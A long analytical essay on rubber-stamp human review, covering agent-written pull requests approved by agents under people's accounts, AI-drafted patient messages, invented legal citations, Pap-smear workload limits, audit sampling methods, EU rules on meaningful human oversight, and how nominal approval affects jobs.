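Counting all code reviews, including those by software, hides how few come from people. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found a recorded review on 71% of AI agents' pull requests, slightly more than on people's requests in the same projects. But in 58% of the reviewed cases, the only reviewers were other agents, so people left a recorded review on only about 30% of the agents' requests. About a quarter of the human comments on those requests were instructions to an agent. The share of requests that people read is probably higher than 30%, because maintainers, the people who run a project, can read a change without leaving a record.

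A merge without discussion is equally hard to interpret. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) describes a manual inspection of 364 merged pull requests from agents, 288 of which showed no reviewer discussion or correction. People visibly intervened in 29 of 49 requests from GitHub's Copilot but in only one of 167 from OpenAI's Codex. The difference may partly reflect how people use the two tools, since a developer can correct an agent's work before opening the pull request.

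Other evidence shows reviewers treating agents more strictly than people. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compares 1,059 requests from agents with 953 from people in five projects, under the same maintainers. Someone other than the author approved 35% of the agents' requests and 53% of the people's. The projects merged about 95% of the requests approved this way from either group.

The larger difference was among requests that nobody else had approved. Projects merged 61% of those written by a person, usually because the author merged their own request, but only 12% of those written by an agent. In one project, maintainers merged a deletion submitted by a person, but the same deletion stalled when it came from a bot account. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) also cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people took 11.8% more rounds to review AI-generated code than human-written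 code.

This strictness may fade with experience. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written requests in 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. The average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 in the earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the latest. Approval of human-written requests in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

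Yu and colleagues think the drop in comments shows that reviewers were becoming habituated and inspecting the code less. But better code would also draw fewer comments, and the agents' makers updated them during 2025. Without a measure of how many errors the code contained, the study can't show whether reviewers had stopped looking or had correctly learned that there was less to find. The median wait for a reviewer's response also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which suggests a growing backlog more than closer reading.

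### Approvals that software submits in a person's name

All these counts assume that whatever a person's account did, the person did, which was often untrue at Bashi AI, a London startup that builds software for analyzing loans. Adam Manji, its technical lead, ran many coding agents at once through his own GitHub login. The company was preparing for a security audit and wanted to show that a second person had approved every change. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) compared GitHub's records with saved transcripts of the agents' work.

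From October 3 to October 16, 2026, people and agents merged 263 changes into the main program, excluding a bot's routine updates. Every change had passed the required automated test and had an approval from an account other than the author's. For 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval came from an agent using Manji's account. Of those 71 changes, 57 also showed signs of AI authorship, but GitHub displayed them as one colleague approving another's work.

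Manji had made some of the decisions in those 71 cases himself and had an agent pass them on. He left others to agents that he had told to review the code critically, and he kept no record of which were which. A North Carolina lawyer once gave his co-counsel the same freedom to sign for him, but the co-counsel was a person whom a court could question.

The company's two other engineers approved the remaining 192 changes through their own accounts, and AI also helped with some of those approvals. One engineer told Manji that review agents read the code, ran the tests and drafted the review. The engineer then checked the agents' findings, read the review text before it was posted and decided whether to approve, usually after reading "a good part" of the changed lines. This is real review, but an engineer who starts from the agents' findings may not notice what the agents missed.

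Both engineers said their reviews mattered most when they tested a change against something outside the code. One ran a test five times and it failed three times, although the automated check had passed. Just reading the changes, or approving again after an update that altered nothing, added little. The same engineer approved two changes on the condition that someone fix a misleading figure. GitHub recorded both as ordinary approvals, and Manji's account merged them without the fix.

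*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a mathematics project in which agents also used people's accounts. The agents wrote a proof in a language that a computer can check. Automated reviewers wrote all 6,426 opening comments on particular lines. Human accounts posted 782 of the 790 replies, but agents wrote those using the developers' logins. Sorting the line-by-line comments by account type would therefore credit people with hundreds of replies they didn't write. People steered the project in more general discussions.

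Even with perfect records, people would disagree about what counts as a second reader. A developer who asks an agent for a change and then reads it is an independent reviewer if the agent is the author, but is reviewing their own work if the agent is only a tool. *3100 Opinions* points out that independent review has become more common if agents count as authors and has sharply declined if they count as tools. The engineers' ethics board faced the same ambiguity when it likened AI to an intern. Treating the agent as a tool is safer for a sign-off rule that requires two people, because only one person has read the change.

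### Doctors' messages and notes

Physicians can also miss errors in AI-written text. Many US health systems use AI to draft replies to patients' online portal messages, and a clinician approves each reply before it is sent. In *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Patient Portal Messaging in Primary Care*, Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) gave 20 practicing primary care doctors 18 simulated patient messages with AI-written drafts, four of which contained errors. On average, the doctors missed two-thirds of the errors, and only one doctor dealt with all four. The doctors sent between 35% and 45% of the erroneous drafts without edits.

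Twenty doctors are a small sample, and people may read less carefully when no real patient will receive the message. But more than a fifth of these drafts were wrong. If errors are rarer in a real clinic, the experiments on rare targets suggest that doctors would miss an even larger share of them.

*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) studied 162 clinicians at Stanford who could start from an AI draft or write their own reply. On average, they used the drafts about 20% of the time. This suggests that clinicians don't automatically send whatever the AI drafts, but it doesn't show how closely they read the drafts they used.

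Speech recognition, an older technology for writing visit notes, gives a measure of what the physician's signature adds. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software and Professional Transcriptionists* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) compared three versions of 217 notes that doctors had dictated. The software's version had 7.4 errors per 100 words. A professional transcriptionist, whom the hospital paid to read the note, reduced this to 0.4 before the physician saw it, and the version the physician signed had 0.3.

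Newer systems write the note from audio of the visit, and many send it straight to the clinician, who must then do the transcriptionist's work as well. The errors are also harder to see. A misheard word often makes a sentence look odd, but these systems can write a normal-sounding sentence about an examination that never took place. The clinician can catch it only by remembering the visit or listening to the recording.

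### Court filings that cite invented cases

A legal citation is much easier to check than a visit note. Language models sometimes invent a court decision, including its name, date and reasoning. A lawyer can look up a citation in a minute or two, so checking 20 takes well under an hour. Few lawyers who filed invented cases can plausibly say they lacked the time to check.

The first widely known case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), began as an injury claim against an airline. Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, used ChatGPT to research a brief, and it gave him decisions that did not exist. Schwartz wasn't admitted to the federal court hearing the case, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief without checking the citations. LoDuca's signature served the same purpose as those of the local counsel in the older cases, who had also done little checking. The judge fined the two lawyers and their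 firm $5,000. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that the rules still make lawyers responsible for the accuracy of what they file.

Courts kept finding such citations after *Mata* made the risk famous. By the end of 2025, a public database maintained by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 court decisions worldwide about AI-invented material. Many involve people who represented themselves, so no lawyer signed for them. The database includes only inventions that a court noticed and wrote about, so it can't show how often lawyers file them.

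Sanctions have grown. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 because 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were fabricated. He had written drafts of the brief, used ChatGPT to improve them and filed the result without reading it through. The court refused to award fees to the opposing lawyers, who hadn't alerted it to the fabrications. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama concluded that fines weren't an effective deterrent. She publicly reprimanded three lawyers and disqualified them from the case. One had added citations from ChatGPT to a colleague's draft, and nobody checked them before filing.

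In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a Georgia divorce case, the trial judge signed an order refusing to reopen the divorce that relied on two nonexistent decisions, made up by either a person or an AI tool. The husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the order, a common practice in busy courts. The appeals court threw out the order and fined the lawyer $2,500 after finding more false citations in her appeal brief. The order would have stood if the wife had not appealed.

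Two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew their own error-filled orders in 2025. Each later told the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee that a staff member had used AI and that the draft had gone out before the usual review.

Reviewers of scientific papers also miss invented references. Naito cites an estimate that about one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 at the major computer science conferences NeurIPS and USENIX Security contained at least two references that were probably invented. Peer reviewers judge the argument and seldom look up every source, so a false reference can pass a thoughtful review. A citation checker would easily find many of these errors, but it wouldn't detect when a real case contradicts what a brief claims about it.

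### When the reviewer is also a machine

Skimming worked somewhat better on the older documents because carelessness often showed, as it did when Linda Green's signature appeared in many different handwritings. AI-written text looks equally finished whether it is right or wrong, so a signer learns less from a quick look. It may also contain fewer errors than the papers that a telemarketer or an untrained clerk prepared, which gives the signer less reason to look.

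Another AI can now do the first reading. GMAC's database could not flag problems in an affidavit, and Cigna's software only compared codes, but an AI reviewer can read a whole code change or brief and flag problems in it. It can do this for every document, however many arrive.

The early evidence on the quality of automated code review is mixed. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) covers 3,109 pull requests. Those reviewed only by software were merged 45.20% of the time, compared with 68.37% for those reviewed only by people, and were abandoned more often. Of the 98 requests with only automated review that were closed unmerged, about 60% had comments in which at most 30% of the content was useful. However, people may choose to review the more promising requests, which would account for part of the difference in merge rates even if the software reviewed well.

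He and colleagues didn't measure how many errors the company's automated reviewers caught, so it's unclear whether automated review made up for the loss of human review. Suppose that a human reviewer who comments catches 80% of errors, one who approves silently catches 20%, and humans and software catch errors independently. With the shares in the table, automated review would have to catch just under 30% of the errors in the requests it covered to make up for the loss. That seems achievable, and it may be why quality appeared to hold steady. If the software tends to miss the same errors as the human reviewers, perhaps because they rely on its findings, it would have to catch more.

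Machine review does less to solve the problem of accountability. Naito argues that a person who approves something because an AI checked it still needs grounds to trust the AI, and that without such grounds the person has certified a review that nobody did. Testing the AI reviewer on documents with known errors could provide those grounds for software, where no law says who must read the code. It wouldn't help a lawyer whose signature certifies his or her own inquiry, or a California insurance doctor who must personally consider the patient's circumstances. Peer review is also shifting toward AI. Naito cites an estimate that 21% of the reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, another computer science conference, were written entirely by AI.

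Naito also answers the argument that nominal approval is acceptable if AI makes fewer mistakes than people do. He says that where errors can cause serious harm, the number of failures matters, and it can rise even as the error rate falls. At the company that doubled its output, about nine times as many changes went through without a human review. To keep more errors from getting through in those changes, the error rate would have to fall by almost 90%, or the automated reviewers would have to catch the extra errors.

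## Tests and rules that keep review real

An approval record shows which account approved an item and when, but an auditor needs other evidence to learn whether a person reviewed it. Signers who know what the auditor measures can often produce acceptable numbers without reading more carefully.

### Signs that nobody read the file

Time per item is easy to check where a computer already logs it. It can expose signers who could not have read what they approved, such as the New Jersey lawyer who spent four seconds on a debt complaint. But a signer can defeat the test by leaving each file open for a few minutes, and a compulsory minimum time would encourage that. The auditor also needs to know how long a proper review takes, which the Utah warrant study couldn't establish. As Naito suggests, an institution could find out by plotting reviewers' daily workload against their errors, then keep the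 workload below the point where errors begin to rise.

Access logs can expose a signer who never opened the file, but not one who opened it without reading it. An incomplete log can also make an honest signer look guilty, as Rajashakher Reddy's defense argued about his radiology company's logs.

A reviewer who never refuses or changes anything is suspicious too. If 2% of items are wrong and a reviewer catches 80% of those, the chance of 500 approvals in a row is about three in 10,000. A reviewer can hide this by refusing an occasional item at random or asking for trivial changes. But a low refusal rate may only mean that the incoming work was good.

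Pap smear screening offers a way to check how informative such rates are. A trained screener examines cells from the cervix under a microscope for cancer and early signs of it. *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* (Renshaw, Brimo and Auger, 2009) compared the share of abnormal smears that each screener at a Montreal laboratory caught with the share of all smears that each reported as abnormal. When the laboratory was catching 85% of abnormal smears, screeners who reported fewer abnormalities tended to miss more of them (a correlation of 0.83). When it caught 88%, the correlation was only 0.28, and in a group of screeners who together caught 95%, it disappeared.

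These groups had only 11 to 15 members, and the researchers selected the last one for its accuracy, which left less variation to explain. The pattern still makes sense. A low refusal rate helps identify bad reviewers where many errors get through, but it is a poor way to rank reviewers who are mostly good.

### Planted errors and second readings

An organization can measure the share of errors a reviewer catches by planting known ones among the ordinary work. Someone who normally catches 80% would miss three in a row less than 1% of the time, so a few planted errors can expose a signer who isn't reading. Measuring a careful reviewer's accuracy takes many more planted errors. Even if a reviewer catches 40 out of 50, the true rate could plausibly be from 67% to 89%.

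Reviewers may learn to recognize the planted errors or warn each other about them, and these errors may be easier to spot than real ones. The mandatory proficiency tests for American Pap screeners have a related problem. The pathologist Ann Moriarty told Paxton (2010), in *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, that people had "gotten a lot better at taking the test", but that there was little evidence that laboratories had improved. One testing program uses slides on which 90% of people agree, whereas daily work includes ambiguous slides. Planted errors are more informative if they arrive unannounced in the normal queue. The office must then remove any that reviewers approve before they reach a court or a patient.

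A reviewer may find an error and still be unable to stop the document. Jarmak recommends testing a review gate with a failure experiment. In an office, a manager could have a reviewer reject an item and then check whether it takes effect anyway.

An auditor can also have someone independent review a random sample of approved items again. Suppose the auditor wants to detect an error rate of 2% with 95% confidence. If 2% of approved items are wrong, a sample of n items contains no errors with probability 0.98ⁿ. That probability must be no more than 5%:

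$$0.98^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.98} \approx 148.3$$

If an auditor checks a sample of 149 approved items and finds no errors, he or she can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 2%, whether the office approved 6,000 items or 60,000.

Finding one error doesn't prove nominal approval, though. In the office of ten reviewers, even proper review left about 0.4% of items wrong, so a sample of 149 would contain at least one error 45% of the time. To find out how much review reduces errors, the auditor has to compare error rates before and after it.

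The calculation also assumes that the second reader spots every error in the sample.

| Share of errors the second reader catches | Sample needed to detect a 2% error rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 149 |
| 80% | 186 |
| 30% | 498 |

The 30% figure is realistic for Pap smears. Renshaw and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which re-reading smears that a screener had passed as normal caught only 30% of the missed abnormalities, and none in the more serious categories. Re-readers who perform like that would not find the serious misses, however many smears they checked. Most US laboratories that measured themselves by re-reading claimed to catch well over 95% of abnormal smears, while large blinded studies found a rate of around 80%.

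The Montreal laboratory dealt with this by doing the quick reading first. One screener looked at each smear for 45 to 90 seconds and recorded a verdict. A colleague then screened the smear in full without knowing that verdict, and a pathologist settled any case that either had flagged. The laboratory used the abnormal smears that only the full screening caught to measure how much the quick reader missed, and from that it could estimate how many both had missed. In a Brazilian comparison by Tavares, prescreening found 132 additional abnormal smears, while re-reading a random 10% found seven. Prescreening covered ten times as many smears, but that explains only about half of the difference.

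### Why scandals are a poor guide to frequency

None of the scandals described so far came from a random sample of signers, and some were discovered only because of a determined lawyer or an unhappy client. If 20 cases are known, there may be 40 in total or 20,000, because nobody knows what share is discovered. A signer who reads half of every document is also less likely to be caught than one who reads nothing, so the known cases are probably worse than typical ones.

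Even a random sample of documents is evidence only about the office that produced them. Federal inspectors re-read 1,200 random smears from Central Pathology Services, a laboratory in Tarzana, California, and judged 45 of them wrong, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tarzana Lab to Lose Medi-Cal, Medicare for Cancer Tests*. That rate of nearly 4% can't be assumed to hold for laboratories in general, because the inspectors were examining this one and more than a dozen others in response to public concern about the industry.

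It may not be exact for Central Pathology either. A month later, the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that the inspectors sampled 1,258 smears and found misdiagnoses in as many as 12%, compared with an industry average of about 5%. The higher figure may include milder conditions, since the inspectors looked for everything from herpes to cancer. The laboratory disputed the findings and said an independent laboratory had reached different results on the same 45 smears.

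### Pap mills and the 100-slide limit

In November 1987, Walt Bogdanich reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that cut-rate "Pap mills" gave screeners an incentive to rush. Some laboratories paid by the case or expected more than 200 slides a day. Several women had died of cervical cancer after high-volume laboratories reported their smears as normal, and Congress responded with the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988. According to Reason's *A Woman's Worry* (1993), three professional societies opposed the law. Specialists argued that none of the offending laboratories had the societies' accreditation, and that Congress should instead make such laboratories apply for it.

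Under the federal rules, nobody may screen more than 100 slides in 24 hours. *Informatics applied to cytology* gives the matching hourly limit as 12.5 slides, or one every 4.8 minutes, so someone who screens for four hours may do only 50. Laboratories must also set a personal limit for each screener based on accuracy, reassess it every six months, and re-read at least 10% of the cases that screeners pass as normal. If a screener exceeds the limit, the laboratory has to rescreen everything that person read that day, according to Robert Bredt, a pathologist who inspects laboratories and spoke to Paxton.

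Moriarty said regulators had chosen the numbers "without any scientific backing". PathologyOutlines, a reference site for pathologists, lists daily limits of 80 slides in Canada, 70 in Australia and 32 in the United Kingdom. Draft standards from New York's Wadsworth Center (2026) limit gynecologic slides to 80, and California has used the same number. Central Pathology said its screeners averaged 81 slides a day, so the federal cap would have barely affected it. California's health director shut down the laboratory, which processed almost 700,000 smears a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Citing Public Safety, State Shuts Down Pap Test Lab*.

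The clearest evidence on speed comes from *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day* (2010), a study at an Indianapolis laboratory. Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues asked three screeners to read smears faster in stages over eight weeks, while the screeners' colleagues re-read every smear. The screeners used an imaging system that selects 22 spots on each slide. If those spots look normal, the screener can pass the slide without examining the rest.

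| | Normal pace | Fastest stage |
|---|---|---|
| Slides a day | 87 | 118 |
| Minutes per slide | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Slides examined in full | 25.2% | 20.1% |
| Slides reported as abnormal | 10.4% | 8.3% |
| Missed abnormalities | 3.8% | 7.0% |

The rise in missed abnormalities could be chance, but the fall in reported ones probably isn't. The study's separate counts for each screener imply 8.6% rather than 8.3%, which is still a clear drop. Three screeners are a small sample, and all went through the stages in the same order, so fatigue may account for part of the change.

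The researchers had told the screeners that the higher numbers were expectations, not quotas, but the screeners set themselves quotas anyway, and two worked to a timer. They ignored subtle signs that would normally have made them examine the whole slide. Sometimes they couldn't tell whether they had seen yeast on the current slide or two slides earlier. In interviews afterwards, they said they had thought less about the patients and hated the guilt this caused.

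In 2003 the US Food and Drug Administration approved the same imaging system for up to 200 slides a day. The highest average in the manufacturer's trial, 230 slides a day, was scaled up to eight hours from the work of a screener who had worked only four and a half hours a day. In 2010, regulators clarified that a slide counts as half if the screener looks only at the selected spots, and as one and a half if the screener then examines all of it.

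Elsheikh (2015) calls the limits for machine-assisted screening "extremely high". He describes a professional recommendation that laboratories average no more than 70 counted slides per screener a day. They should also examine in full at least 15% of slides or twice the percentage found abnormal, whichever is greater. A screener who examines 20% in full could still read 100 actual slides a day, because the 80 not examined in full would count as 40 and the other 20 as 30. The minimum share is meant to prevent the shortcut that the Indianapolis screeners took, but a hurried screener could meet it by glancing over the easiest slides.

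Giving people more time also changes how they compare with the machine. *Assessment of manual workload limits in gynecologic cytology* reviews three large trials and finds that automated systems were significantly less sensitive to atypical cells than unaided screeners who read no more than 50 slides a day and spent at least six minutes on each.

Moriarty believes the workload limits are one of the main reasons Pap testing has improved since 1988. This is plausible, because the limits ended daily quotas of 200 slides. But laboratories have also adopted better slide preparation and a test for the virus that causes most cervical cancer, and nobody has isolated the effect of the limits. The compulsory 10% re-reading probably helped less, because second readers find few missed abnormalities.

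Some laboratories have come to treat the cap as a target. Bredt estimated that laboratories set 95% to 99% of their screeners' personal limits at the legal maximum, which defeats the purpose of judging each person's accuracy. He had also never seen a laboratory notice its own violations. Many checked the daily total but forgot to adjust it for hours worked until an inspector did the calculation.

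Careful review also costs money. *Effect of the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988* (1992) used a simulation to estimate that reducing missed abnormalities from 15% to 5% would prevent 66 invasive cancers per 100,000 women screened. If higher prices kept some women from getting tested, that number could fall to 11. These figures depend on untested assumptions about price, but the same objection applies to any rule that slows review: the added cost could undo some of the benefit.

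### A caseload cap for disability judges

The US Social Security Administration limits how many disability appeals it assigns to each judge per year. In 2011 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that one judge, David Daugherty of West Virginia, had decided 1,284 cases in a year and awarded benefits in all but four. In a 2,000-hour working year, that leaves about 93 minutes per case, and the medical files can run to hundreds of pages. The agency set the limit at 1,200 new cases a year and lowered it in steps to 720 by 2015, which allows two hours and 47 minutes per case.

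Daugherty later pleaded guilty to taking more than $600,000 from a lawyer whose clients he approved. A cap on his caseload would have limited how many cases he could decide corruptly, but it wouldn't have made him read them.

The agency also expected its judges to decide 500 to 700 cases a year. Their union sued, arguing that this pushed them toward awarding benefits, because an award takes less work than a denial. In *Association of Administrative Law Judges v. Colvin* (2015), a federal appeals court treated the complaint as a dispute over working conditions and dismissed it. A judge who needs four hours per case can decide only 500 a year, barely the minimum, so the cap alone does not protect a slow, careful judge.

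Judges' award rates fell from above 60% in 2010 to below 50% a few years later. The agency had also retrained judges and reviewed more of their decisions, so the cap on each judge's cases can't explain the whole drop. A lower award rate also isn't necessarily more accurate. By 2016 more than a million people were waiting for a hearing. The cap wasn't the only reason, but limiting each judge's cases lengthens the queue when the number of judges doesn't keep up with claims.

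### Limiting what comes in

A queue stops growing only if fewer items arrive or reviewers finish more of them. Naito would therefore charge people for the review time they consume. A patent office or journal would score each submission by counting features such as pages, claims and references. It would divide each count by the typical figure from past submissions, raise any result below one to one, and multiply the results. An application with twice the usual number of pages, claims and references would score 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Because the score uses only counts, the office can decide what to admit without first judging the content.

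Each person's ordinary submissions would go straight into the queue, up to a set limit. For each submission beyond that, the submitter would have to spend perhaps two hours at an office that verifies identity, and longer for high scores. Someone who used software to write 100,000 applications would still have to wait in person for each one over the limit. Reviewers would read each submission thoroughly and stop when the week's hours ran out.

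A company with a valuable application would pay somebody to wait. Naito acknowledges this, and doesn't recommend the waiting rule as it stands because it would burden disabled people and those who live far away. He offers it as proof that an institution can make submitting more demanding for applicants without using up reviewers' time.

In his simulations, which rest on assumed growth rates, load exceeds capacity a median of three years later than it does when the institution only adds reviewers. If applicants learn to beat the score within about six years, this advantage disappears in most runs. After ten years, half of all demand still exceeds capacity in the median run, compared with 82% with added reviewers alone.

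One crude rule is to limit how much each person can submit. In 2026 arXiv, an online archive where researchers post papers before peer review, limited each submitter to two submissions a month. It is too early to know the effect, and arXiv doesn't review papers as closely as a journal would. A limit on numbers also gives people a reason to put more into each submission. After the European Patent Office introduced fees for extra claims in 2008, applicants similarly filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection.

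Limits on access may also fail in court. In 2007, the US patent office adopted a rule that would have let applicants file up to 25 claims without meeting extra requirements, but it withdrew the rule two years later after a legal challenge.

Mortgage servicers and insurers control their own output, so they don't need to charge anybody to limit it. They could prepare only as many affidavits or denials as their signers have time to read. The 2012 foreclosure settlement did not require this, but it did restrict pay that rewarded speed.

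### Certifying the process and a sample

Another approach, used in American litigation, is to stop claiming that a person has checked every item. Each side in a lawsuit must hand over relevant documents, and a lawyer signs the response to certify that it follows a reasonable inquiry. Firms traditionally had people read everything. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), Andrew Peck, a federal magistrate judge in New York, allowed a different method for about three million emails. Lawyers would label a sample, software would use those labels to rank the rest, and the lawyers would correct it over several rounds. They would then read a random sample of 2,399 documents that the software had rejected, to estimate how many relevant ones it had missed.

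Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack compared such methods with full manual review in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient Than Exhaustive Manual Review* (2011). The software-assisted teams found 77% of the relevant documents on average, while people who read everything found 59%. The assisted teams had to read only 1.9% of the documents, so reading every item isn't always more accurate. Grossman and Cormack had picked two especially successful teams, so the results show what the method can achieve rather than what a typical firm would get.

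A lawyer who signs on this basis certifies that the method performed well enough overall. Nobody vouches for each document, which is tolerable when one email among millions seldom decides a case. But a homeowner facing foreclosure needs the right decision on their own file. Almost 1,200 errors could still occur in a batch of 60,000 decisions even if a sample of 149 had none, and no signer could explain any of those errors to the person affected.

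Sampling is also poor at catching rare errors that lead to disaster. A random check of the Hyatt Regency's drawings could easily have missed the connections that failed. One compromise is to sample decisions that would do little harm if wrong and review the rest individually, much as California lets software approve insurance claims but requires that a clinician make any denial.

### What counts as involvement in European law

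European law has tried to define how much a person must do for a decision to count as human. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions, such as when the person explicitly consents, but even then the person can demand human intervention.

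Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities finalized in 2018, a company cannot avoid Article 22 by adding a person who only clicks "approve". Oversight has to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this idea in April 2023 to drivers whom Uber had dismissed for alleged fraud. Uber said specialist staff reviewed such cases and two of them had to agree before it deactivated an account. A lower court had accepted that people made the decisions, but the appeals judges held that Uber had not shown the staff's role to be much more than symbolic. The company hadn't established what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had, and nobody had heard the drivers' side before dismissing them.

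The Amsterdam judges put the burden of proof on the company, which has the records. In California, by contrast, a regulator would have to prove that an insurer's doctor hadn't considered a patient's file. The Amsterdam ruling also shows that a second approval adds nothing if the company can't show that either reviewer examined the case. But the ruling did not set a minimum time or workload, so a company can't know exactly how much review is enough. It also did not decide whether the drivers had committed fraud.

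In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made Article 22 harder to avoid in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score to decide whether to grant a loan. A bank employee's final signature therefore doesn't necessarily make the decision a human one.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act instead regulates how companies design AI systems. Once the Act's provisions for high-risk systems apply, providers must build those systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. The article specifically mentions automation bias. A separate article requires organizations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An overseer with every power in Article 14 could still get only 90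 seconds per file because, as Naito points out, mandates like these specify what reviewers must do but not how capacity will keep pace with volume.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that requiring human oversight can do harm. He examined 41 policies and concluded that they rely on people to judge when an algorithm is wrong, which the evidence suggests people mostly can't do. The presence of a human then makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt, and officials can blame that person when it fails. Green would require an agency to first justify using the algorithm at all, then provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review.

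In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price accept that adding a person often fails to correct errors, but they point out that the person may serve other purposes, such as treating the people affected with dignity, slowing a process down or being answerable for it. They want lawmakers to state which purpose they intend and design the role for it. Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), accepts that overseers may be incompetent or badly motivated and proposes safeguards such as collective decisions and limited terms.

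Cigna's history supports the case for slowing review down. The cost of proper review had protected patients from denials of cheap tests, even if the doctors were no better than software at judging the claims. Patients lost that protection when doctors began signing denials in batches.

Green's objection is therefore strongest against rules that require only a person's presence or signature. The testing he proposes would also need to be repeated after adoption. An agency might test its reviewers at 20 cases a day and then give them 200, and only planted errors or a new independent sample would show whether the oversight still worked.

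## What nominal approval does to paid human work

A law that requires a signature doesn't fix how many people an employer must pay to provide it. That depends on how long each signer spends. Dividing the review load by the hours one person works gives the number of full-time reviewers an office needs for a coverage ratio of one:

$$N = \frac{V \times L}{H}$$

If V items arrive in a period, each needs L hours of review, and a full-time reviewer works H hours in that period, an employer needs N = VL/H full-time reviewers. If signers spend only a tenth of L on each item, the employer can get every document signed with a tenth of N.

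### Cigna's denials in full-time doctors

Cigna's doctors signed about 300,000 denials over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to records ProPublica reviewed. That comes to 100 hours, less than a third of the roughly 333 hours one doctor works in two months at 2,000 hours a year. If we assume it takes five minutes to open a file and read the relevant part, the same denials would have taken 25,000 hours, or 75 doctors. At ten minutes each, they would have taken 150 doctors.

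The table repeats the calculation for ten times as many denials, and for an AI assistant that cuts a real review to one minute.

| Denials in two months | Doctor's time per denial | Doctor hours | Full-time doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 1.2 seconds | 100 | 0.3 |
| 300,000 | 1 minute, with AI assistance | 5,000 | 15 |
| 300,000 | 5 minutes | 25,000 | 75 |
| 3,000,000 | 1.2 seconds | 1,000 | 3 |
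| 3,000,000 | 1 minute, with AI assistance | 50,000 | 150 |
| 3,000,000 | 5 minutes | 250,000 | 750 |

If volume stays the same, the assistant eliminates 60 of the 75 jobs. If volume also grows tenfold, the insurer needs 150 doctors, even though each review takes a fifth of the time. But three doctors could sign all three million denials if they spent 1.2 seconds on each.

Whether the reviews took 0.3 doctors or 75 depended on how Cigna interpreted its duty to have a doctor review the claim. A former executive who helped conceive the system told ProPublica that he and others thought it might fall into a "legal gray zone", and that Cigna's legal department approved it.

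Cigna probably wouldn't have hired all 75, though, because denying a cheap claim the old way often cost more than paying it. "They were paying all these claims before. Then they weren't," said Ron Howrigon, another former Cigna executive. If a regulator had forced Cigna to keep the old process, the company might have created few jobs for doctors and paid a large number of claims.

The doctor's reading time is a small part of the cost of reviewing a claim. At an assumed $150 an hour, five minutes costs $12.50, while Cigna expected to save about $135 on each nerve test it refused to pay for. If software collected the records and did the clerical work, Cigna might find it worthwhile to pay a doctor to read files it previously didn't review. AI could therefore create some reviewing jobs by lowering the cost of review.

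### Three outcomes for jobs

Under enforced review, somebody makes sure each item gets the time it needs, so the number of jobs grows with volume. Pap smear screening comes closest to this. An American laboratory that handles 700,000 smears a year needs at least 28 screeners if each works 250 days and reads the legal maximum of 100 slides a day. Under the British limit of 32 slides a day, it would need 88. To place a case in this group, an auditor would need to find that reading hours rise with the number of items and that reviewers still catch planted errors when the office gets busier. The slide limit does more to ensure the first condition than the second, because a laboratory has to employ the 28 screeners even if they skim.

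Under nominal approval, a few signers can cover any volume. The Congressional Research Service defined robo-signing partly by staffing, as a small number of people signing a large number of documents. Signs of the practice are approvals that come faster than anyone could read and output that grows without more reading hours. At GMAC, checking 400 documents a day for 15 minutes each would have kept 12 or 13 people busy, but the company relied mainly on Jeffrey Stephan. It also employed notaries and the 14 people he supervised. The signature requirement therefore supported a fair number of jobs at GMAC, but most of the work was printing, stamping and carrying paper, nearly all of which electronic signatures can eliminate.

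In the third outcome, machine review with a human name attached, software checks each document competently and a person signs whatever it passes. Identifying such a case requires testing the software on documents with known errors, first alone and then with the signer involved. If the results are the same, the signer can be held responsible but adds no review. The effect on employment is much the same as under nominal approval, but the people who rely on the documents are better protected. Testing the software still provides a little paid work. A monthly sample of 149 items at 15 minutes each takes 37 hours, about a quarter of one job, however many items the office approves.

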